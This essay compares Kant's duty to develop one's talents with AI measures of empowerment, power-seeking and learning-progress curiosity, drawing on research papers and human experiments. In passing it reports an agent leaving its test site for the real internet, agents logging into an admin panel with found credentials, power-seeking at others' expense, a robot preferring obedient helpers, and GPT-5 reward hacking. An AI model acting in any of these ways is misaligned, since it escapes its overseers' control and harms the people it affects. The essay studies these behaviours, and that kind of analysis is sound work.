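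POWER as first defined can't represent this benefit. It assumes that the agent already follows the best possible policy for whatever goal it has, which leaves it nothing to learn. This assumption can give odd results. For example, because some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, Marta would count as having the power to win the lottery.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but two of them are almost impossible to find by chance. At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random. Later it learns how to reach three of the states, and eventually all five. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, its power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6 through learning alone, since the world stays the same.

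Rewarding an agent for being ready for any goal is probably the closest formal counterpart to Kant's duty of natural perfection. Such an objective rewards the agent's own abilities before anyone knows which goal it will have. But the benefit depends on how much effort learning takes and how much time is available. If Marta is spending one weekend in Lisbon, an hour with a phrasebook might help her, but a three-year course wouldn't. Improvement is also useless for some goals. A robot whose only goal is to stay in the bay where it is already parked has no reason to learn where the other bays are.

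### Estimates for language-model agents

Cells on a grid are easy to count, but an agent that browses the web reads and writes text, and two differently worded pages may describe the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method for this problem called EELMA, which converts text into lists of numbers so that similar descriptions get similar lists. It then estimates the influence of an agent's action by measuring how much knowing the action improves the prediction of a later observation from the current one.

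EELMA estimates what Song and colleagues call effective empowerment, the influence an agent has under its actual policy, rather than the maximum influence it could have, as in the original definition. A robot that could reach five cells but always stayed put would have an effective empowerment of zero. Effective empowerment is therefore more sensitive to skill, because an agent with many options has to use them to score well.

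EELMA's estimates closely followed the true values in two text-based games where the researchers could calculate them. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, the agents' rewards fell, and their effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

The researchers then tested four models, all now superseded, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four areas, models with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth area, online shopping, showed no such relationship. Its tasks also required reasoning about prices, so an agent could navigate the site well and still give the wrong answer. When the researchers pooled their WebArena comparisons, the correlation was only 0.39,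 though this was higher than for simpler measures such as the number of different pages an agent visited.

Some of the failures show that a model can have high empowerment without doing its task well. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on a simulated copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test site and wandered around the real internet. In a separate test of customer-service agents, smaller models appeared more empowered than larger ones on retail tasks because they invented many invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. These commands influenced what happened next but didn't help any customer.

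Song and colleagues also had agents find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the approximation can.) The researchers suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains unexpected access. This seems sensible, since someone monitoring an agent may want to know about new powers before it's clear how the agent will use them.

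### Possible ends and ends set by reason

Both measures resemble Kant's maxim in assessing an agent's readiness before anyone has chosen its goal. But Kant describes natural perfection as cultivating one's faculties for "the ends set before us by reason", while empowerment isn't limited to such ends. Klyubin and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure doesn't depend on what actions or states mean. In their companion paper, they imagine a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash its own eyes detect. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

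Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can serve that person badly. Suppose Marta might want any one of four train tickets. One machine sells all four, which gives her four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. Another sells no tickets but lets her choose among 1,024 background colours, which gives her 10 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would send her to the second machine.

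Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on the probability that a person would attain each goal if she pursued it. By that measure, the first machine is clearly better. The measure would also fall if someone rewired the first machine so that every button produced the wrong ticket. Marta would still control which ticket came out, so her empowerment would still be 2 bits, but she would never get the ticket she wanted if she kept pressing the button for it.

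An engineer could try to bring these measures closer to Kant by including only worthwhile goals. Turner and colleagues' formula allows this, because it averages over whatever distribution of reward functions the engineer chooses. But the result depends heavily on that choice. For example, if the distribution rewards only being switched off, the off state has the highest possible power. The engineer would therefore have to judge which goals are worthwhile before using the formula, because the formula provides no way to determine this.

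Kant also writes of "all sorts of possible ends" in the same passage, which sounds much like the engineers' aim. The two phrases are compatible if he means that a person should become generally capable because reason will give her ends that she can't yet foresee. On that reading, her range of skills may be almost as broad as an empowerment-maximising agent's, but her purpose in having them is narrower. This leaves open whether the narrower purpose makes some skills not worth developing.

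### Power over other people

Klyubin and colleagues introduce empowerment with examples that include money, high status among chimpanzees and striving for domination. All of these give an individual more options, but some do so by leaving others with fewer.

Suppose a robot has a human assistant who will carry out any of eight orders, each with a distinguishable result. She adds 3 bits to the robot's empowerment, just as a pushable box with eight possible positions might. If she ignores the robot's orders and chooses her own tasks, she adds nothing, however varied and useful her work is. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore have a reason to prefer an obedient assistant to an independent one, and perhaps to make its assistant more obedient.

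Song and colleagues list indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions among the things that empowerment doesn't capture. This is true if the influence never shows up in the states an engineer measures. But if those states include what the assistant does, her obedience counts toward empowerment. A further complication is that what the robot can achieve depends on how she behaves. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the definition for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

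The evidence about POWER is also incomplete. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower others. It doesn't always do so. For example, Marta gains options by learning Portuguese without taking any away from her mother-in-law.

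Kant's duty has less of this problem because it concerns a person's own faculties. Controlling an assistant wouldn't make anyone more perfect in his sense, although learning to persuade people might. More importantly, Kant's reason for the duty limits how people may use what they gain. Marta should develop her powers because the capacity to set ends is an end in itself, and her mother-in-law has that capacity too. Marta can't consistently justify improving herself by the importance of that capacity and then ignore it in someone else. Neither empowerment nor POWER includes such a reason, so a designer who wanted to protect other people would have to add a separate rule.

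### Useful for every goal, but still conditional

Kant would call the case for empowerment a recommendation rather than a law. Klyubin and colleagues call seeking status, money and control "a good rule of thumb" for someone who doesn't know what to do. The instrumental convergence thesis has the same form, since it gives an agent reason to improve itself as a means to whatever it already wants.

A defender of the thesis might say that the difference hardly matters. If self-improvement helps with every goal, Marta can't escape the advice to improve herself by changing goals, as she could with the advice to learn Portuguese. It would apply to her as long as she had any goals, which in practice looks a lot like a categorical imperative.

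Kant's treatment of happiness suggests how he would reply. He thinks nobody can stop wanting to be happy, yet he still counts advice about happiness as hypothetical, because its authority comes from that desire. For Kant, then, an "ought" that applies to everyone is still conditional if it applies only because of something they want.

The difference matters in practice because the thesis holds only for most goals. Bob may want only to keep lying in his hammock. He already has the hammock, and studying would not make it more comfortable. For him, as for the robot whose goal is to stay parked, self-improvement would take effort and bring no benefit, so the convergence argument gives him no reason to improve himself. Kant's duty still applies to him, because it holds "even without regard to the advantage" that improvement would bring.

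This makes Kant's claim both stronger and harder to defend. To recommend self-improvement to Marta, someone needs to show only that it would probably help her get what she wants, and the mathematics of POWER supports that under stated conditions. But telling Bob that he is doing wrong requires Kant's argument about humanity, which the mathematics cannot replace.

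## A duty compared with a built-in drive

Bob wants nothing that learning would get him. A progress-driven agent is his opposite, because an engineer has built it to practise whenever practice is improving its skills. If such an agent does by nature what Kant says people ought to do, as it may seem to, Kant would see that as a reason to deny that it has the duty.

### What nobody could fail to want

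Kant holds that whatever a person "inevitably wills" cannot be a duty, because a duty constrains someone to adopt an end reluctantly, so one's own happiness is not an obligatory end. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he adds that it would be foolish to command people to try to be happy, since nobody commands what a person "infallibly wishes to do". At most, one could command the means to happiness or supply them. Marta may be bad at making herself happy and might benefit from advice, but nobody has to persuade her to want happiness.

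Happiness can still come under a duty indirectly. Kant allows that a person may have a duty to keep out of poverty, because poverty and pain tempt people to do wrong. The end of this duty is her own morality, and her comfort is a means to it. So duties can govern how a person manages an end even if she inevitably has that end.

The robot arm practises whatever it is getting better at, and its program never decides whether to follow learning progress. If this counts as willing its own competence, the arm wills it inevitably because of how engineers built it, much as people want happiness because of their nature. By Kant's rule, competence could not then be a duty for the arm. This is an inference from his rule, since Kant never considered such machines. It also generously assumes that the arm has a will. If it has none, it has no duties at all, because a duty can only bind something with a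 will.

One might compare the arm to Kant's holy being, which has no duties because nothing in it resists the moral law. *Foundational Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, another translation of the *Groundwork*, says that "ought" is really a "would" for any being whose reason meets no hindrance. But a holy being does what is right because its reason recognises it as right. The arm, by contrast, would follow a new rule just as steadily if an engineer changed one line of code so that it practised only what it was worst at learning.

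An engineer could also weaken the arm's drive to practise, for instance by subtracting an energy penalty from its reward. Suppose the reward for each practice session is the arm's learning progress minus 0.05, and the reward for resting is 0. When progress is 0.20, practice yields a reward of 0.15, so the arm practises. When progress falls to 0.03, practice yields −0.02, so resting is the better option. The arm then no longer always seeks competence, and its behaviour even somewhat resembles a human taste for comfort.

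That still wouldn't give the arm a duty. Kant says that virtue is more than self-constraint, because one inclination can hold another in check. If Marta goes to class only because her fear of looking foolish outweighs her wish to stay on the sofa, she isn't acting on a principle. The two terms in the arm's formula are at best rival inclinations of this kind. To have a duty to adopt an end, a being must be able to neglect that end, and must also be able to recognise a reason for adopting it.

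### Perfection as an end and as a foundation

Kant's own writings seem to contain a more direct objection to a duty of self-perfection. In the *Critique*, he rejects six things that philosophers had proposed as the foundation of morality: education, the civil constitution, physical feeling, moral feeling, the will of God and perfection. He defines perfection here as fitness for all sorts of purposes, which in a human being means talent and the skill that strengthens it. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, he tells people to cultivate almost exactly these qualities.

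He objects, as Baumann pointed out, that such fitness is good only in relation to ends someone already has. In a theory based on this fitness, talents could motivate Marta only through the happiness she expected from them, such as the pleasure of chatting with her mother-in-law.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant also objects that the idea of perfection is too empty to show what a person should aim at, and that attempts to make it more specific tend to be circular. Marta could improve her Portuguese, her chess or her skill at forging signatures. Someone who says that only the first two would perfect her is probably already relying on a moral judgement, so perfection can't explain morality. Kant still prefers basing morality on perfection to basing it on moral feeling, because it at least makes the question a matter for reason.

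Kant can consistently reject perfection as the foundation of duty and still require it as an end, because the theory he rejects is about why duties bind people, while his own claim is about what one of those duties requires. A law can require drivers to fit snow tyres in winter without getting its authority from the tyres. Similarly, Marta ought to develop her powers because a law binds her to, whether or not the idea of being accomplished appeals to her.

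Happiness has the same double role. Kant considers one's own happiness the worst of the proposed foundations of morality, yet he makes the happiness of others an obligatory end. He explains that a person ought to promote it because a maxim that excluded it couldn't be a universal law, whether or not she has an interest in the result. Since he treats both obligatory ends this way, the apparent contradiction is unlikely to be an oversight. But his position requires a moral law with its own authority. Without one, the duty to develop one's talents would reduce to the theory he rejected.

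Competence is the foundation of the progress-driven arm's motivation. The arm chooses what to practise using a measure of progress, and no prior principle makes progress worth having. In heteronomy, Kant says, the will receives its law from "a foreign impulse" that acts on a natural constitution suited to receive it. This is a fair description of an engineer's formula acting on a network designed to respond to it. Only a will can be heteronomous in the moral sense. But Kant also calls natural causes heteronomous, because something else always determines them to act, and the arm is heteronomous in that sense.

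### Leaving a skill and neglecting one

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi explain in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (2024) that a progress-driven agent leaves a skill that has stopped improving, since there may be nothing new to learn. If the arm stops practising block-pushing because its success rate has levelled off at 60%, its owner may be disappointed, but the arm has broken no rule, and any fault is in its design.

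People can also give up a skill without fault. Ines may drop the cello after a year of little improvement, as long as she does something else with her abilities. Her behaviour towards a single skill can therefore be exactly like the arm's.

The duty and the drive differ when progress stops everywhere. If all the arm's skills have levelled off and each session still carries an energy penalty of 0.05, every kind of practice has a negative value, and the best policy is to stay still forever. Bob might reason in the same way after three failed hobbies and go back to his hammock. The arm would have done well by its own objective, but Bob would have failed in his duty, which never depended on practice being rewarding. His lack of progress was a reason to change his approach, perhaps by trying a different teacher or a fourth hobby, but not a reason to give up.

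The duty and the drive also differ over skills that need maintenance. Suppose Marta has learned to resuscitate people and gets it right in 97% of drills. She won't improve much, but without an annual refresher she will get worse. A drive for learning progress gives her no reason to take the refresher until the skill has faded. Even then, she may not find out that it has faded unless something makes her test it, since people who neglect their talents seldom test them.

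Even if she tested herself, the decline would draw her back to the skill only if her mind, like CURIOUS, measured progress by its absolute value. Chartouny and colleagues recommend that measure for artificial agents, but they also call for new experiments to decide between interpretations of learning progress. So it seems unsettled whether human curiosity leads people back to a fading skill or away from it.

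The arm can fail in a different sense, by missing a goal it set itself, but Kant's duty is not about success at particular goals. Ines can fulfil hers even if no orchestra ever hires her. Bob attempts only naps, so he may succeed every time without fulfilling his duty.

### Room for choice and the highest score

Kant's duty leaves a person latitude about how, and how much, to develop herself, but an agent that maximises a score has no such latitude. If one plan would earn it 10.0 in total and another 9.9, an ideal maximiser would never choose the second. Ines doesn't have to compare medicine and music this way. The random choices that engineers build into such agents don't amount to latitude either, because they are only a way of finding more progress.

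An engineer could come closer to Ines's position by using a threshold. Suppose the agent earns 1 point if it has a success rate of at least 0.8 on any three of ten skills, and nothing otherwise. There are 120 ways to choose three skills from ten, and each earns the same point. If effort and speed don't matter, the agent has no reason to prefer one set to another.

But a threshold leaves out the merit a person can earn by doing more. Kant says that the more closely someone holds herself to a wide duty, as if it were strict, the more perfect her virtue is. If the threshold is three skills, a fourth adds nothing. For a maximiser, every skill it could have improved and didn't is a loss. Ines may deserve credit for a fourth skill, but she does no wrong if she stops at three.

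A more sophisticated formula might reproduce this pattern of scores, but it would still measure skills, whereas Kant assesses the maxim. Two people with the same skills could deserve different verdicts if one took her development seriously and the other acquired her skills by accident.

### How far people follow their own progress

Human beings are the obvious test of whether a drive for competence can replace the duty, because psychologists have long thought that people have such a drive. In 1959 Robert White argued that drives such as hunger and thirst couldn't explain why well-fed animals explore or why infants spend so long handling objects. He proposed a separate motive, effectance, to deal effectively with one's surroundings, and thought that acting on it produces a feeling of efficacy.

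Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed later, counts competence as one of three basic psychological needs, along with relatedness and autonomy. Autonomy here means experiencing one's actions as one's own and doesn't involve universal laws, as it does for Kant. People suffer when these needs aren't met, as they do without vitamins, but they may not reliably pursue what would meet them.

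Engineers' work on learning progress has let researchers ask more exactly whether people choose what to practise by how fast they are improving. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right.

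In the easiest family, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined what they ate. In the second, they varied in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on a combination of both. In the fourth, the computer assigned food at random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 required turns with each family, players made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal beyond finishing the game. Everyone received a dollar, however well they did.

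| | No learning goal (186 people) | Told to learn for a test (196 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the easiest family | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Time on the second family | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Time on the third family | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Time on the random family | 23.4% | 36.9% |
| Mastered all three learnable families | 52 people (28%) | 88 people (45%) |

To explain these choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as

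$$U = w_{PC}\times PC + w_{LP}\times LP.$$

Here $PC$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and $LP$ is the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ differ from person to person. A model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 74% of the people without a learning goal and 71% of those with one. So people seem to respond to their own progress as well as to how often they are right, even without instructions to learn.

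Following progress also appeared to help. Of the people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families on which they made many mistakes. The second group did worse because they spent more and more of their time on the random family. The researchers grouped people by how they had played, so the comparison doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

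Other experiments support a weaker version of the same finding. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, had 55 adults guess where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. The players could switch characters whenever they liked and won nothing for good guesses. They were more likely to stay with a character while their guesses were improving, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in progress reduced their tendency to leave by about 12%.

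When players did switch, novelty influenced their choice more than expected progress did. A one standard deviation increase in a character's novelty multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, though the effect of novelty faded as the game went on. Poli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 64 games, in which the progress people reported was unrelated to what they chose next. The researchers suspect that people are poor at reporting their own progress.

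The tendency appears early in life. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave a similar hiding game to 102 four-year-olds in the Netherlands. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and those more interested in making progress learned better.

### Whether the duty lapses

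If people wanted to become more competent as inevitably as they want to be happy, they would have no duty of natural perfection under Kant's own rule. The experiments don't support the idea that this desire is inevitable. In the monster game, the weight on learning progress, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged only about 0.08 in the group without a learning goal, with a standard deviation of 0.64. With that spread, many people must have had a negative weight, meaning their choices leaned away from progress. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* also reports that people vary greatly in how much they explore.

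The experiments also leave out idleness, the temptation that worried Kant most. Players in the monster game had to make 250 choices and could only decide which family to play with, not whether to play. The analyses also left out some of the least exploratory people. Ten and colleagues didn't fit their model to the 17 people who mastered nothing, and Poli and colleagues excluded four adults who never switched characters. So these studies give evidence about where people direct their curiosity once they are already playing, but not about how often they choose curiosity over comfort.

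Kant would probably say that people often choose comfort over developing their talents. The man in the *Groundwork* who neglects his talents prefers to enjoy himself, and Kant doesn't say he lacks curiosity. A duty requires only that people can be reluctant to do something, and they can be reluctant to do even things they usually like.

The main finding of *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, a 2026 study, is that expected effort doesn't affect how curious people are. This is compatible with this reply, because people can be curious about something without practising it. Marta may be just as curious about the Portuguese subjunctive after hearing that it takes 40 hours to learn, and still not spend that time on it.

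Some people do have an overwhelming drive. Suppose a classmate of Ines's can't keep away from her violin. By Kant's rule, she has no duty to want to practise, because she can't help wanting to. But her drive is only to play the violin, while the duty is to develop her powers so that she is fit for whatever ends she may adopt. If she never learns to manage money or judge character, she still has powers to develop.

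Kant could also appeal to the difference between a drive, which is only a pull towards practising, and a maxim such as "I will keep my abilities in use." The two may lead to the same practice for years. But Kant compares a good habit without firm principles to a mechanism, and he warns that it may not survive new temptations. Marta's drive might fade when her Portuguese stops improving or when television becomes more appealing, but her maxim would still apply.

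This reply is weaker than it looks if it rests on Kant's claim that adopting any end is a free act, which would mean that nature can give Marta a desire for competence but can never make competence her end. Kant also says that everyone has happiness as an end by nature, so he can't rule out in advance that nature has made competence an inevitable end too. He has to rely on the observation that a desire for competence, unlike the wish to be happy, often loses to other desires. The experiments on learning progress make that factual claim more plausible.

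The monster game also suggests what a deliberate aim can add to a drive. Both groups gave progress about the same weight, but people told to learn were more likely to master all three families. They also spent 37% of their time on the random family, where nobody could learn anything. Resolving to learn seems to have kept people at difficult tasks, including hopeless ones, and attention to progress helped some of them leave the hopeless ones. Kant's duty and the engineers' rule could therefore work well together. The duty would give a person a reason to practise, and her sense of progress would help her decide what to practise next.

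An instruction from researchers is not a duty, and a person can follow one without adopting an end. Ten and colleagues connect their results with self-determination theory's claim that people are more likely to make an outside goal their own if they have a sense of agency. That claim fits Kant's view that only Marta, not her employer, can make Portuguese her end.

### Two replies on the agent's behalf

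A defender of artificial agents could object that the comparison so far wrongly treats reward as what the agent pursues. Reward only shapes the policy during training. An engineer can stop computing it afterwards and the arm will go on pushing blocks. What the arm has learned to pursue may also differ from what the reward measured. Suppose the target corner was always under a lamp during training. A policy of pushing blocks towards the lamp would have earned full reward, and nobody could have distinguished it from a policy of pushing them to the target until somebody moved the lamp. So even if engineers rewarded competence, the agent may not seek competence, let alone seek it inevitably.

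Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, give this reply some support. They treat goals as abstractions that an agent can form from lower-level rewards and values. In one scenario, an agent rewarded only according to how visually striking things were developed representations of itself and of goals that amounted to purposeful reaching. But they also show that hidden goals, combined with the agent's detection of its own effects, can explain any reward function. If a goal-based description is always available, finding one is poor evidence that an agent has adopted an end in Kant's sense.

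The reply also covers only part of the system. CURIOUS uses learning progress only to set the odds of selecting each type of goal, not to reward the policy. Whatever the trained policy may be pursuing, the goal selector follows learning progress by design. The inevitability rule therefore still applies to the selector, but only if a few lines of arithmetic can count as having a will.

In people, too, aims can determine what counts as a reward, as well as the other way around. According to *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people can attach value to abstract outcomes they have never seen before and learn from them, although they learn less well this way. If Marta decides that a green square means success, green squares begin to work as rewards. Similarly, what counts as success for an autotelic agent depends on the goal it has selected.

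Kant discusses the idea that rewards and punishments are only "machinery in the hand of a higher power" to keep rational creatures striving for happiness. He says that this would reduce the will to a mechanism and destroy its freedom. An engineer who writes reward functions seems to resemble that higher power. With goal-dependent rewards, the engineer no longer has to dictate each aim, but still supplies the general rule by which the agent selects its aims, so Kant's worry still applies to that rule.

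A Kantian might object that the agent's principles can't be its own because somebody else put them there. The defender can reply that evolution, parents and teachers shaped Marta's reason too, and Kant would have to accept this reply. He grants that every human action, considered as an event in the world, has causes that one could trace back without end, but he thinks the same action can be free when one considers the person as a rational being. The test in Kant's *Groundwork* is whether a being must regard its own reason as the author of its principles. If it can act only under the idea of freedom, he counts it as free for practical purposes, whatever produced it.

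The robot arm doesn't meet this condition because it has no way to ask whether progress is a good reason to practise. Its history isn't the reason, since Marta can learn that evolution made her curious and still ask whether her curiosity is a good reason to study tonight. An agent that could examine its own selection rule, and give it up because of an argument, would be a much harder case.

It would be hard partly because Kant doesn't think observation can reveal freedom. In his view, people know they are free only because they are aware of being bound by the moral law. An engineer who found only causes in such an agent's code would not have shown that it was unfree, since a neurologist would find only causes in Marta's brain too.

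## Which skills are worth having

An agent that could examine its own rule for choosing goals would need a standard for judging that rule. Learning progress can't be that standard, because it measures how fast a skill is changing, not whether the skill is useful. A robot arm that gets better at knocking cups off a table can make as much progress as one that gets better at setting them down. Kant's duty seems to leave a similar gap, since a person could train her powers for years without asking what they are for.

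### Who writes the list of goals

In most autotelic systems, engineers largely decide before training which skills are worth having. Colas and colleagues report that most of the methods they surveyed rely on goals and rewards that an engineer defined in advance. In a maze, the goals might be all the positions inside the walls. One project built its goals from a fixed vocabulary of relations, such as being near something, seeing it or holding it. In CURIOUS, each goal type covers a part of the agent's observations that engineers picked by hand, according to *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025).

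A goal space can be huge and still contain little variety. To build Little-Zoo, Gaven and colleagues combined two verbs, "grasp" and "grow", with 25 things: six objects, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores and water. Each goal applies a verb to one of these things and adds four more items from the same 25, which gives

$$2 \times 25^5 = 19{,}531{,}250$$

goals. But there are only 50 combinations of a verb and a thing, and the other four items supply the rest of the variety. However much the agent learns, it will never set itself the goal of keeping a lion away from a cow.

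Some agents learn their goal space instead. A method called RIG compresses an agent's observations into short lists of numbers and draws goals from the compressed space, so the goals resemble what the agent has already observed. Colas and colleagues think this kind of limit drastically reduces the discovery of new behaviour. They contrast it with children's ability to invent goals, and with a program called IMAGINE that recombines familiar phrases into goals it has never encountered. Even in these cases, engineers choose the sensors or the language from which the agent builds its goals. Other projects don't address where goals come from. *HERAKLES* (2025), for example, describes how to reuse mastered goals as steps towards harder ones, but assumes that some other mechanism has already produced the goals and their reward functions.

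Language makes it easy to produce new goals, but an agent with a limited training budget can explore only some of them, as *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper suggests that the agent may need common-sense knowledge from outside, perhaps from a language model, to steer it towards the right ones.

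### Learnable but trivial

Favouring learning progress helps an agent avoid impossible goals, but not pointless ones. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, imagine an agent that gets stuck rearranging silverware in slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is new and the agent gets better at the task, so a rule that favours novelty or progress would keep it rearranging silverware.

Suppose a kitchen robot is making progress of 0.1 on each of 90 cutlery arrangements and 0.2 on cracking an egg. If it divides its practice in proportion to progress, the egg gets

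$$\frac{0.2}{90 \times 0.1 + 0.2} \approx 2\%.$$

The robot is improving twice as fast at cracking eggs as at any single arrangement, but it spends nearly all its time on the arrangements because there are so many of them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for which goals are interesting tend to fail once an agent optimises for them. For instance, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless results that differ only superficially. They instead use a language model to judge interest, because it has learned from the large amount people write about what interests or bores them. By "interesting" they mean roughly that a task is worth learning and sufficiently new.

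Their method, OMNI, works as follows when the list of tasks is finite.

1. The system tests the agent regularly and gives each task a weight based on recent learning progress.
2. It sends a language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to assess. The prompt gives the aim of learning as many interestingly different skills as possible, and includes some examples of choosing interesting tasks.
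3. The language model predicts which tasks people would find interesting.
4. The system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then rescales the weights into probabilities and draws the next task.

If the model labelled all 90 cutlery arrangements boring, their combined weight would fall from 9 to 0.009, and the egg's share of practice would rise from 2% to about 96%.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They chose 15 tasks to count as interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, from two to ten, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each made of up to five instructions in sequence. They counted a task in either environment as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the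 time.

| Median over ten runs | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Agents trained with OMNI learned more tasks in total than agents trained with learning progress alone, even counting the boring tasks that the OMNI agents mostly avoided practising. This is probably because an agent that can find and cut wood needs little separate practice to collect five pieces.

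The researchers also replaced the language model with a filter that always gave the right labels, and the agents did almost equally well with either. But in Crafter, a label was right if it matched the researchers' own division of tasks into interesting and boring. The result is good evidence that a language model can reproduce that division, which is a fairly easy one. It provides little evidence about harder cases, such as whether an agent should learn to repair a clock or to play a tune on it.

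### Language models that invent the tasks

OMNI also works without a fixed list of tasks. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. For example, when the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up an apple, GPT-4 proposed picking up the knife, slicing the potato with it and finding the coffee machine. Agents trained this way succeeded more than 60% of the time on 13 tasks, compared with 2 tasks for agents that followed learning progress alone. But the second group chose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of judging what is interesting. GPT-4 may have helped mainly by proposing tasks the agent could do.

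A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), uses language models for still more of the work. The system starts from three task descriptions and keeps an archive of every task the agents have tried, including those they failed. It picks a task from the archive, retrieves similar ones, and prompts a language model for a new task that is interesting and learnable. A language model then writes the program for a simulated world, along with its reward function. Next, a model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if the model rates it uninteresting. Otherwise an agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already mastered. If the agent fails, the system revises the task a limited number of times before recording it as a failure.

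In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the system then combined the two into a harder bridge. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, the system left the box out of later platform tasks. The engineers no longer listed the goals, but they still supplied the physics simulator, the robot, the prompts and the first three tasks.

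Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that did not check whether tasks were interesting. They call this version "Learning Progress Only", although neither version selects tasks by measured progress. The full system did significantly better on two measures. The first counts the tasks that agents solved and that a language model considers interesting. This measure favours the full system, because only that system was designed to produce tasks that such a model finds interesting. The second measures how widely the tasks spread across a map of their descriptions and code. It avoids this bias, but it comes from runs in which the researchers skipped training and assumed agents could learn every task. It also measures variety, which is only part of what makes a skill worth having.

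Zhang and colleagues also warn that if engineers trained a task generator to maximize its score from the model of interestingness, the generator might find tasks that score well without being interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with new human evaluations.

### How language models choose potions

OMNI uses language models in place of human judgement about what to try next. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (March 2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues tested whether language models choose similar goals to people.

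The task was an alchemy game with six potions. Each potion had a secret recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. On each turn, players chose a potion, tried a sequence of ingredients, and learned whether it was correct. Some of the harder potions shared hidden structure with easier ones, so solving one could help with another. After a short practice phase, players had 144 turns and could attempt any potion on each one. They then took a surprise test on every recipe. Players received no extra reward for learning the recipes, so any effort they made to learn them was largely self-motivated.

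The researchers compared 175 people with five language models, each of which played a text version of the game 50 times. One model, Centaur, had received extra training on data from psychology experiments to imitate human participants.

| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
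| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose the same potion as on the turn before | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions chosen (0 to 1.79) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

The last row gives the entropy of each player's choices. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for one who picks all six equally often. People came close to the maximum, and they typically worked out one recipe after another and then practiced them in rotation.

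GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept using it, so it was right on 87% of its free turns but knew little more than one recipe in six when tested. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, which means collecting signs of success without achieving what they are supposed to indicate. That may be a little harsh, since the instructions never asked the models to learn every recipe, but most people tried to learn them all without being asked.

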